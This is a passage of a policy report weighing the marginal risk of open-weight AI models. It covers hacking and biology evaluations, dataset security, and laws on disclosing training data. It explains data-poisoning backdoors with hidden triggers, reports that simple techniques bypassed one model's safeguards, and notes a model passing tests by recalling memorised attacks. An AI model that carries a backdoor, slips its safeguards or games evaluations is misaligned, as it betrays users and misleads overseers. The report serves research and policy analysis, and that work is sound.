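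A decisive experiment would train filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model at several sizes, including sizes close to the frontier. The removed data would have to be unavailable to the public, such as new laboratory measurements on a harmless virus. Independent teams would try to restore the filtered models' lost ability on fixed budgets, ranging from a hundred dollars to the cost of training a new model. Some teams would receive the removed data, some only public data on related viruses, and some no biological data beyond what the filter had kept. The organisers would compare the restored models with the unfiltered ones on practical laboratory problems as well as on predicting text or sequences. They would repeat the experiment's restoration attempts every year as fine-tuning methods improve.

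The teams without access to the data left out of training would provide the most useful result. If they failed at every budget while the teams with that data succeeded, filtering combined with controlled access would be a good reason to let developers publish the weights. If they succeeded using public data on related viruses, governments would have to restrict much more data than current proposals do, or developers would have to keep the most capable biological models closed.

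## How much danger an open release adds to what already exists

An attacker gains nothing from a new open model if another one already offers the same help, however well or badly its developer filtered the training data. Much of the dispute is therefore about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. Over a given period, it is

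$$\text{marginal risk} = P(\text{harm with the release}) - P(\text{harm without it})$$

People can use search engines, closed models and rival open models whether or not the release happens, so these count toward the risk in both cases. The risk without the release also depends on what other developers will publish later, which nobody knows. Marginal risk, the difference between the two, can be negative if defenders gain more from a release than attackers do.

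### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that publishing a model adds 0.2 percentage points a year to the probability of a catastrophic attack, for as long as nobody else has published an equal one. (This figure and the others in the example are invented.) If a rival will publish an equal model in six months, the release adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 percentage points in total. If no rival ever will, the risk continues year after year. Over five years, ignoring other sources of risk, it comes to

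$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^5 \approx 0.01$$

or about 1 percentage point, ten times as much.

If a rival will publish an equivalent model six months later, a developer's open release adds less danger, but it also adds less benefit, because hospitals and start-ups would soon have the rival's model anyway. The rival's release is therefore a reason to think the developer's decision matters less, but it doesn't show that publishing is right.

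Now suppose two developers have equal models, and each expects the other to publish in six months. Each calculates that its own release would add at most 0.1 points of risk, accepts that, and publishes. The world then faces a risk of about 1 point over five years, which it would have avoided if both had held back. Both developers did the arithmetic correctly, but each one's forecast came true only because the other reasoned the same way.

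A government writing a rule for both developers should compare both publishing with neither publishing, a difference of 1 point. If the rule binds only one developer and the other publishes anyway, it prevents at most 0.1 points. The case for mandatory testing therefore depends heavily on whether Chinese developers would take part.

Small increases in danger can also add up across releases. A developer may compare its model only with the best open model already available and find that it adds 0.02 points a year. After ten such releases, the total is 0.2 points a year, though no single release looked important.

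### What the US government concluded in 2024

NTIA, the American telecommunications agency, looked at marginal risk in its 2024 report on open weights and found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks. The report's chapter *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* explains that models were changing too fast for the agency to tell whether open ones posed more marginal risks than benefits. NTIA could not say how far open weights lowered the barrier to making biological or chemical weapons, or whether they helped hackers more than they helped research on cyber defence.

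Commenters from Johns Hopkins University told NTIA that the danger from open models with biological capabilities was grave enough for the government to prepare export controls on models, though they did not ask it to impose them at the time.

NTIA's conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it was a finding of uncertainty. People who cite it as proof that open weights are safe misread it. Since then, evaluators have made the most progress on the narrower question of how far open models trail closed ones.

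### How far open models trail closed ones

Evaluators usually express the gap between open and closed models as a time lag. They find the closed model that performs about as well as the open one, then count the months between the two releases.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from school exams. It gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

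$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

It then finds the values that best fit the actual results, which lets it combine tests from several fields into one score per model. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

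DeepSeek itself put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. V4 did better on the tests DeepSeek picked than on CAISI's, some of which are private, so developers cannot train on them. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also warns that private tests may overstate it, because testers often access open models through outside companies that may run them badly.

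CAISI also reported that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes this, pointing out that the gap on Artificial Analysis' index had stayed roughly constant, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, puts the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

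Three Chinese releases followed in the summer of 2026, and evaluators paid particular attention to hacking. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI (2026) found that it matched a closed model from the previous December in general ability and Claude Opus 4.6, from February, in cyber ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached a similar estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It put the lag at four months on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. UK AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

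Kimi K3 followed in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. The two institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards a working attack on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
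| Flaws through which the model could run any code it liked | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The two institutes conclude that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. Their simulated network had no staff or software defending it, so a real company's network should be harder to attack.

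In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet and put it about four months behind the American frontier (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). Lee and Barry put it further behind, using Epoch AI's cyber index (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, 2026).

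| Open models tested | Evaluator | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | About 8 months |
| Leading models since January 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, September | Cyber | About 4 months |
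| GLM-5.3 | Lee and Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The lag may have grown since. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported an estimate that Chinese models were up to nine months behind, and that their developers were finding it harder to rent American chips and distil American models. On Artificial Analysis' index, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and the best closed one, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. The gap was six points in April, but the index has since changed its method, which may account for some of the increase.

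Both sides can cite a short lag between closed and open models as evidence. Supporters of open weights can argue that an open model adds little danger, since closed models could do the same things a few months earlier. Supporters of testing can reply that those closed models came with safeguards and monitoring. Like UK AISI, they see the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before the same capabilities become available without those protections.

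An attacker whom closed developers keep out has to use the best model available for download. For that attacker, the danger a new open model adds depends on how long another open model would take to match it, and in the summer of 2026 that time was very short. Kimi K3's weights were due about six weeks after GLM-5.2's, and GLM-5.3 followed about a month later. At the invented rate of 0.2 points a year, a six-week lead adds about 0.02 points. On that basis, Z.ai and Moonshot could each have called the danger from their own release negligible. Yet the skills that anyone could download improved a great deal in ten weeks. In Anthropic's tests of taking full control of a program, GLM-5.2 failed all 100 tasks and GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4%.

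### What open models add for hackers

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to trusted defenders, succeeded in 56. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never got past those of the Claude models.

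If that comparison is right, the closed models on public sale were a poor substitute for GLM-5.3 in an attacker's hands, and its release added a lot of danger. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in the result. CAISI, which does not sell models, roughly agrees about GLM-5.3's abilities, but only Anthropic has reported that Claude's safeguards held. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI separately evaluated the earlier GLM-5.2 and found it only months behind closed models in ability but far behind in safety.

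Anthropic also had security researchers work with the models. One researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws. The model turned them into a working attack in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of work from the researcher. In another session, GLM-5.3 found new flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. That took a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention.

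Experts carried out these demonstrations, with no comparison group attempting the same work without the model. The results show that an expert needs little time, but not how long the expert would otherwise have taken or whether a novice could have done the work. Tests of a model working alone have the same limitation, and a model can sometimes pass them from memory. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 refused nothing and completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks. Memorised code made such results harder to interpret, since recalling a published attack is much easier than inventing one.

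Open models can add risk even when they offer no new skills, because they are cheap. At advertised prices, UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The V4 runs were not equivalent, because V4 got much less far through the network. But on shorter tasks that V4 and Opus 4.5 always solved, the cost per task was $0.28 with V4 and $12.50 with Opus 4.5. A criminal who attacks thousands of small targets may care more about that price difference than about having a model that is a few months more advanced.

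The public record of misuse provides little evidence about open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes researchers' fears about GLM-5.2, but these are predictions, not cases of misuse. The Chinese military allegedly used Meta's Llama models in breach of their licence, but China could have built its own. Boko Haram mostly used closed models, judging by the tools the Cambridge researchers named.

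### What open models add for defenders

The best-known defensive case is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in of July 2026, after Claude had refused much of the work. The marginal benefit of a release, like its marginal risk, depends on what would have been available without it. Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could have tried another open model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, asked a closed provider for a version that refuses less, or done more of the analysis by hand. Any of these might have worked, but more slowly or less well, and speed matters during an incident. The case is therefore good evidence that defenders benefit from having some capable open model, but much weaker evidence that they need each new one.

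Defenders can also benefit from models without an open release. Anthropic says that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. That helps the organisations Anthropic chose and the users of the software they repaired, but a small company outside the programme may have nothing better than an open model for checking its own code. One security firm recommended GLM-5.2 for defensive work, and Anthropic's researchers reported the browser flaws they found with GLM-5.3 to the browser's maintainers.

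Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Firefox's developers publish the code for their security fixes before the updated browser reaches users, and anyone who reads a fix can work out what was wrong. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn these fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for six releases of the browser at roughly $1,000 each. Software companies can fix flaws much faster than drug companies can make vaccines, but this result suggests that they may have to be even faster. Publishing the fix and shipping the update at the same time would close this particular gap.

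### What open models add in biology

UK AISI warns that the lags measured for hacking don't carry over to biology. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro varied a lot by subject. GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in CAISI's comparison.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |
| Olympiad and research problems in physics, chemistry and biology | 74% | 79% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 90% | 96% |

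The open model nearly matched closed models on written science. If the same is true of dangerous biological knowledge, closed models contain little of it that open models lack, and an open release mainly adds freedom from safeguards and monitoring. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. CAISI also says in its full assessment that people who run an open model themselves can bypass the model's safeguards anyway.

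An exam score does not show that a model helps anyone grow a virus. The tests that led companies to add safeguards in 2025 do not show this either, because their results are compatible with a large effect or none.

For specialised biological models, researchers can sometimes compare the released model with the alternatives. Even after Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses, an existing tool was better at spotting mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity. An attacker who had that tool would have gained nothing from Evo 2 for this task, so the marginal risk was close to zero, even though the fine-tuning had partly reversed the data filter. Evo 2 might still add risk for tasks that no other tool does well.

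The misuse that Anthropic reported in September involved its own closed model, so it is little evidence about open ones. Biologists often build on one another's published models, which benefits research but doesn't show that open models would help a country stop an outbreak in time. If Amodei is right that attackers have the advantage in biology, giving attackers and defenders the same amount of help would do more harm there than in cybersecurity.

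### Why a quiet record proves little

Some supporters of open weights point out that capable models have been available for years without a disaster. This is almost no evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose again that open models add 0.2 percentage points of risk a year. The chance of two years passing without a disaster is then 99.6%, compared with 100% if they add nothing, so two quiet years barely distinguish the two cases. Even a risk of 10% a year would leave an 81% chance of two quiet years. At the usual 95% confidence level, two years without a disaster rule out only annual risks above about 78%.

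The record also comes from years of experience with models weaker than GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in the late summer of 2026, so it provides little evidence about GLM-5.3.

Investigators are also more likely to notice misuse of closed models. Anthropic learned about its suspicious users because they were sending requests to its servers. When somebody runs GLM-5.3 on private hardware, no outside company receives the requests, and investigators can't always tell from the finished malicious code which model wrote it. A list of known cases will therefore overrepresent closed models, which makes it a bad guide to which kind attackers prefer.

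A lack of observed harm is more informative for common harms than for rare ones. Criminals attack companies every day, so if open models made ordinary hacking much easier, security firms and insurers should see more intrusions, or more skilful ones, within months of a major release. They would still have to separate the effect of open models from that of closed ones, which improved over the same period.

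### Measurements that could change minds

A randomised trial would most directly measure how much an open model helps attackers. The organisers would randomly assign novices and experts to three groups and give them a harmless task, such as breaking into a test network or growing a safe virus, that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. The first group would have only a search engine, the second would also have a closed model with its safeguards on, and the third would have a search engine and an open model with its safeguards removed. The difference in performance between the last two groups would show what the open model adds to what people can already use. A matching trial with defenders would show what it adds for them.

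Several other measurements would also help:

| Measurement | Result that favours open release | Result that favours testing or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the randomised trial | The open model adds little for attackers, or more for defenders | The open model adds much more for attackers |
| Time until another open model has the same dangerous skill | Weeks, whatever the rules say | Many months, or a similar time that a shared rule could lengthen |
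| Time to install a repair compared with time to build an attack | Most users install the repair first | Attackers usually finish first |
| Models found on computers that police seize from attackers | Few recent open models | Many recent open models |
| Success of determined attackers against closed models' safeguards | They usually get through | They rarely do |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. If criminals can regularly get dangerous help from closed models, keeping weights private protects people much less than Anthropic's tests suggest, and an open release adds correspondingly little danger.

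The trials would have to be quick. A study that takes three months to recruit people, run the tasks and analyse the results would have produced results on GLM-5.2 only after two models better at hacking had replaced it. Organisers could prepare the tasks and recruit participants in advance, then start as soon as a developer announces a model. Z.ai's two-week delay would not have been long enough for a laboratory trial in biology, but might have been enough for a small trial in hacking.

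## Whether publishing a dataset makes it less secure or easier to check

People who want to do harm with AI can tamper with the data that other people's models learn from, or search a published dataset for something useful to them. Keeping a dataset secret stops them only if it withholds something they cannot get elsewhere. Publishing it helps if outsiders notice a problem that its makers missed, and notice it soon enough. The balance between these risks and benefits is different for planted documents, illegal images and personal records.

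### Planted documents

Data poisoning means planting material in a dataset so that models trained on it misbehave. One form creates a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so they usually miss the backdoor.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If that were true, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. They used a harmless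 backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish when a trigger appears in the prompt.

With 250 planted documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, but with 100 it failed. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no extra protection. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If an attacker had needed to plant 0.1% of the tokens, as previously assumed, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

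The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an open-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of planted examples largely determined whether the trigger worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results do not show that anyone could do the same to a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives later safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. More complicated misbehaviour might take more poisoned documents. The models trained from scratch received at most about 40 training tokens per weight, whereas the larger Olmo 3 model received about 170 in its main stage of training.

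Keeping a dataset secret does little to prevent poisoning, because an attacker can plant a page on the web without knowing who will collect it. Developers of closed models collect web pages too. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that it trained Claude 4 partly on publicly available internet text.

Secrecy may still keep some useful details from an attacker. A published dataset shows which sites a developer relies on, and published filtering code lets an attacker check in advance what the filters would catch. If many developers reuse the same open dataset, one successful attack could affect all their models.

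Publishing a dataset helps defenders more than attackers. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to act first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. A closed developer can do this privately, but its customers have to trust that it did. With a fully open model, anyone who discovers a trigger can search the data for it, find out where the planted text came from and warn everyone else who used that source.

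Finding planted text without knowing the trigger is much harder. In Olmo 3's main training stage, 250 documents of the length used in the study would account for about one token in 13 million. Nobody could find them by reading, so the advantage of openness depends on good automated tools. Open models help researchers develop those tools. For some experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training a Pythia model from halfway through, which was possible because EleutherAI had published its code and checkpoints. They kept their own code and poisoned data private because those could have helped an attacker.

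On balance, inspection helps more than secrecy against poisoning, mainly because so much of the data that attackers would target is already public.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-known case of outsiders finding illegal material in a training dataset involves LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION published in March 2022. The dataset contained the web addresses and captions of 5.85 billion images, but not the images themselves. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

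In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included child sexual abuse material. Looking at such images can be a crime, so Thiel had to find them without viewing them. He narrowed the search using scores LAION had published for how likely each image was to be unsafe. Software then compared the remaining images with digital fingerprints that child-protection organisations and technology companies keep of known abuse images. The search found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

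LAION withdrew the dataset that month. It then worked with child-protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation, which supplied lists of known images and addresses. In August 2024 it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, without 2,236 links that matched those lists.

Supporters of open data can point out that Thiel found the images because LAION had published the dataset. A company that had privately collected the same pages could have trained on the same images, and no outsider would have known. The correction also helped more people than a private one would have, because anyone with an old copy could clean it by comparing it with the new version.

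Opponents can reply that LAION should never have published those links. For 21 months, anyone could download a list that included the addresses of abuse images and scores that helped locate them. Withdrawing the dataset did not delete the copies people already had or change the models they had trained. The delay also shows that publishing a dataset does not guarantee that anyone will check it promptly.

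Both sides are right about this case, but the dataset could have been inspected without being published. LAION could have run the fingerprint check with the same organisations before releasing anything. Those organisations keep their fingerprints private, partly so that offenders cannot use them to test which images would escape detection. The check therefore needed a few trusted inspectors with a secret list. A company could give the same inspectors access to a closed dataset, and the law could require it to. Without such a requirement, Thiel would have needed LAION's permission to look if the dataset had not been published.

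Fingerprints identify only images that somebody has already reported. Finding new abuse images requires other methods, as does finding legal pictures that should not be in a training set. In 2024 Human Rights Watch found photographs of 170 Brazilian children in LAION-5B after examining less than 0.0001% of it. Some captions or web addresses included the children's names.

### Re-identifying people in anonymous records

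Removing names from a dataset often fails to hide who is in it. Re-identification means working out whose record is whose, usually by matching the records with another dataset that includes names.

Suppose a hospital publishes a record for each of the 10,000 residents of a postal district. It removes the names but leaves each person's sex, date of birth and diagnosis. Two sexes and 80 years of birth dates give 2 × 80 × 365 = 58,400 possible combinations. If the residents are spread evenly across them, the chance that nobody else shares a given person's combination is

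$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{58{,}400}\right)^{9{,}999} \approx 0.84$$

About 84% of the residents are unique in the file. Anyone who has a voter list with names, addresses and birth dates can look up these residents' diagnoses. If the hospital publishes only the year of birth, there are 160 combinations, and about 62 residents share each one. The file is then much safer, but less useful to a researcher who needs exact ages.

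Real populations are less evenly spread, but the danger is similar. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postal code, sex and date of birth could single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63%. Sweeney had already used a voter list to find the hospital records of the governor of Massachusetts.

A foreign intelligence service can identify people in anonymous datasets on a much larger scale than a university researcher can. It might look for officials with debts or illnesses that make them vulnerable to blackmail, or use location records to find out who visits a military base. It may also have better data for matching. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, a theft that American officials blamed on China. Such a theft makes some later releases less important, because the thief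 already has much of the information, but it makes others more dangerous, because the thief can use the stolen records to identify people in them.

Outsiders can also test whether a published dataset is anonymous, as Sweeney did, but by the time they find a weakness, the records are public. That exposure cannot be reversed, unlike a planted document, which a developer can remove before retraining the model. Controlled access is therefore safer for detailed personal records, and the organisation holding them can hire experts to attempt re-identification before it releases anything. Approved researchers can still use the data in a trusted research environment, an arrangement that Bloomfield and colleagues would extend to dangerous pathogen data.

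### American limits on foreign access

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data took effect in April 2025. It covers transactions that would let six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela), or people and companies linked to them, access Americans' data. It applies once the amount of data passes a threshold within 12 months.

| Type of data | Applies above |
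|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as on a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints, faces and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

The rule sets no threshold for certain data about government staff or sensitive government sites. It bans selling or licensing any of these kinds of data to the listed countries, as well as other deals that would give them bulk genomic data. Companies may still make many other supplier, employment and investment agreements involving covered data if they follow federal security requirements.

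The rule covers even anonymised or encrypted bulk data, which makes sense because re-identification can be easy. But it excludes data already lawfully available to the public in government records or widely distributed media, including unrestricted open-access repositories.

As a result, an American company cannot legally sell 500 anonymised genomes to a Chinese laboratory, but the laboratory can download the same genomes if they are in an open repository. That is reasonable for data that is already public, since banning a sale would achieve little if the buyer could get the files free. But the rule leaves a gap for new data, because it is aimed mainly at commercial dealings. It does not seem to stop a researcher from posting a new collection free online, although privacy law or a funder's conditions might. The rule also does not cover most web text, so it does little to restrict the open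 datasets used to train language models.

The rule exempts work done under federal grants, which includes much American medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has its own limits for that work, and since April 2025 it has barred institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access repositories, which hold genetic and other detailed data about research participants. Anyone can still use the data NIH publishes openly.

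The NIH ban makes it harder for a foreign state to get these records through an ordinary application. It does not affect copies that institutions have already downloaded, and it cannot stop a spy from stealing data or working through a university in another country. It also shuts out Chinese cancer researchers who have no connection to intelligence work. The policy is easier to justify for detailed genomes than for summary statistics, which reveal much less about individuals.

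### Disclosing a summary instead of the data

A government can also require developers to describe their training data without releasing it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of what they trained on, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers public and private datasets, crawled websites, users' data and AI-generated data. Developers must list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. They must also describe how they find and remove illegal content.

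The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a developer's global annual revenue, whichever is greater.

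A similar California law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a "high-level summary" covering 12 categories, including whether the data contains copyrighted work or personal information. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* notes that the law does not define how detailed the summary must be. The law exempts systems developed for national security and offered only to federal bodies.

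A summary itself carries little security risk. An attacker could guess most of a list of the biggest websites in a dataset, and a count of medical records does not identify a patient. Developers have objected mostly on commercial grounds. The AI company xAI challenged the Californian law, arguing that it would reveal trade secrets and compel speech. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that a federal court denied the challenge in March 2026 and that xAI is appealing.

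### What developers have published

In January 2026 almost nobody had complied with the European rule. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found five summaries. They graded each for transparency and usefulness, using 242 measures. Transparency meant that the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness meant that people could find and understand it well enough to act on it, for example by asserting their copyright.

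In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort and colleagues reported that four of the five training data summaries passed. Switzerland's Apertus scored straight As, and Microsoft's Phi failed. None of the leading developers had published a summary. Blankvoort and colleagues concluded that rich companies could write one, since small open-source teams had.

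The leading companies began to comply around the time enforcement started. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July 2026, and OpenAI last updated its summary for GPT-5.5 on 29 July. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 summaries by 7 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. More than 30 went to companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor joined informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

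By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, and the lab had graded 64 of them. It believed that another 46 models needed a summary, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and several of Google's Gemini models. The timing suggests that the threat of fines did more than the duty alone to get companies to publish at least something.

| Model | How open it is | Transparency | Usefulness |
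|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Fully open | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Fully open | B+ | A+ |
| Adobe Firefly | Closed | C+ | B+ |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | C+ | C |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | Closed | C+ | D+ |
| xAI Grok 4.5 | Closed | C | C |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | Closed | C | D+ |
| Meta Muse Spark | Closed | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek V4 | Open-weight | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | Open-weight | D | F |

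Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, supported the original study, and a grading system that rewards detail will favour projects that publish everything. But Adobe's grade shows that a developer can write a useful summary without releasing its data, and DeepSeek's grades show that releasing the weights doesn't guarantee a good summary.

The low grades mostly reflect missing details. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl but did not say which version, so readers could not look up the pages. Some were vague, saying for example that they "may use" a method to filter illegal content. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child abuse material. This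 omission is striking after LAION-5B, though it doesn't prove that xAI failed to remove the material.

The template is partly to blame. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, from the think tank Open Future, criticizes the EU for settling for broad ranges instead of the precise figures proposed for the size and make-up of datasets. The Californian disclosures are vague too. Orr notes that OpenAI lists broad categories such as public internet sources, licensed datasets and user data, but does not explicitly say whether these include copyrighted work or private information.

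### What each kind of access can reveal

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that these laws often require too little information to meet their goals. It distinguishes a written description from several kinds of access to the data itself. One is a membership query, which returns a yes or no on whether a particular item is in the dataset. The table applies the paper's categories to the three security problems.

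| Access | Planted documents | Illegal images | Personal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written summary | Shows the main sources, but not a few hundred bad pages | Shows whether the developer claims to screen for them | May show that personal data is present, but not whose |
| Membership query | Can confirm that a suspect page is in the data | Lets inspectors check for known images | Lets people check for themselves, but also lets others check on them |
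| Random sample | Will probably contain few or none | Will probably contain few or none | Shows what kinds of personal data are common |
| Full access | Allows a complete search | Allows a complete search | Exposes everyone in the data |

A sample is especially likely to miss rare material. The 2,236 links that LAION removed were about one in every 2.6 million entries, so a random sample of a million entries would have had a 68% chance of containing none of them.

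Membership queries are more promising, but they need limits. If a dataset contains only people with HIV, confirming that a named person is in it reveals that person's diagnosis. A developer could let people ask only about themselves, and let child-protection organisations check images in bulk. Shen and colleagues say that no current data transparency policy requires membership access. They also warn that providing it is costly and may reveal how a company trains its models.

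### Whether disclosure leads to accountability

Outsiders usually can't check whether a disclosure about a dataset is true without the data itself. Shen and colleagues compare the problem to American food labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008 the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Checking a training dataset is harder than measuring vitamins in food, so a law that relies on companies to describe their own data could do worse than food labeling law.

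California's law seems especially likely to have this problem. It names no agency to enforce it, and Shen and colleagues expect the attorney general to enforce it under the state's general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A full disclosure could help copyright holders sue the developer for far more than that, so a company may find it cheaper to be vague. The EU can impose larger fines and demand documents, but WilmerHale says the Commission will not audit the content itself. The Commission can act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of independent experts.

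Orr objects more fundamentally that even an accurate list would show what a developer used but not why. Somebody decided which pages a crawler should visit first, which languages to favour and what counted as low quality, and a tidy summary written afterwards hides those choices. Orr thinks people need to know the reasons in order to contest them.

That argument works well for bias, where the dispute is often over the choices themselves, but it is less convincing for the security problems. People could demand that LAION remove abuse images without knowing why it had included them, and a poisoned page is harmful whatever the developer's reason for collecting it. The main obstacle in those cases is access to the data. Thiel could search LAION-5B, but neither the EU nor California requires developers to let outside researchers search their datasets.

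## What governments can restrict, and what the restrictions achieve

Disclosure laws give a government some leverage because developers want to keep selling in its market. It has less leverage over an open model, since people who have downloaded the weights need nothing more from the developer. A government can act at five points in a model's life, but at each point some people are out of its reach.

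| Point of control | Who a government can compel | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chipmakers, exporters and data centres that depend on American chips | Smuggled chips, chips already in place and chips that China makes itself |
| Training | Developers at home, and companies that sell data, computing power or model access to developers abroad | Customers who hide who they are |
| Release | Developers at home, before they publish | Developers abroad, and every model already published |
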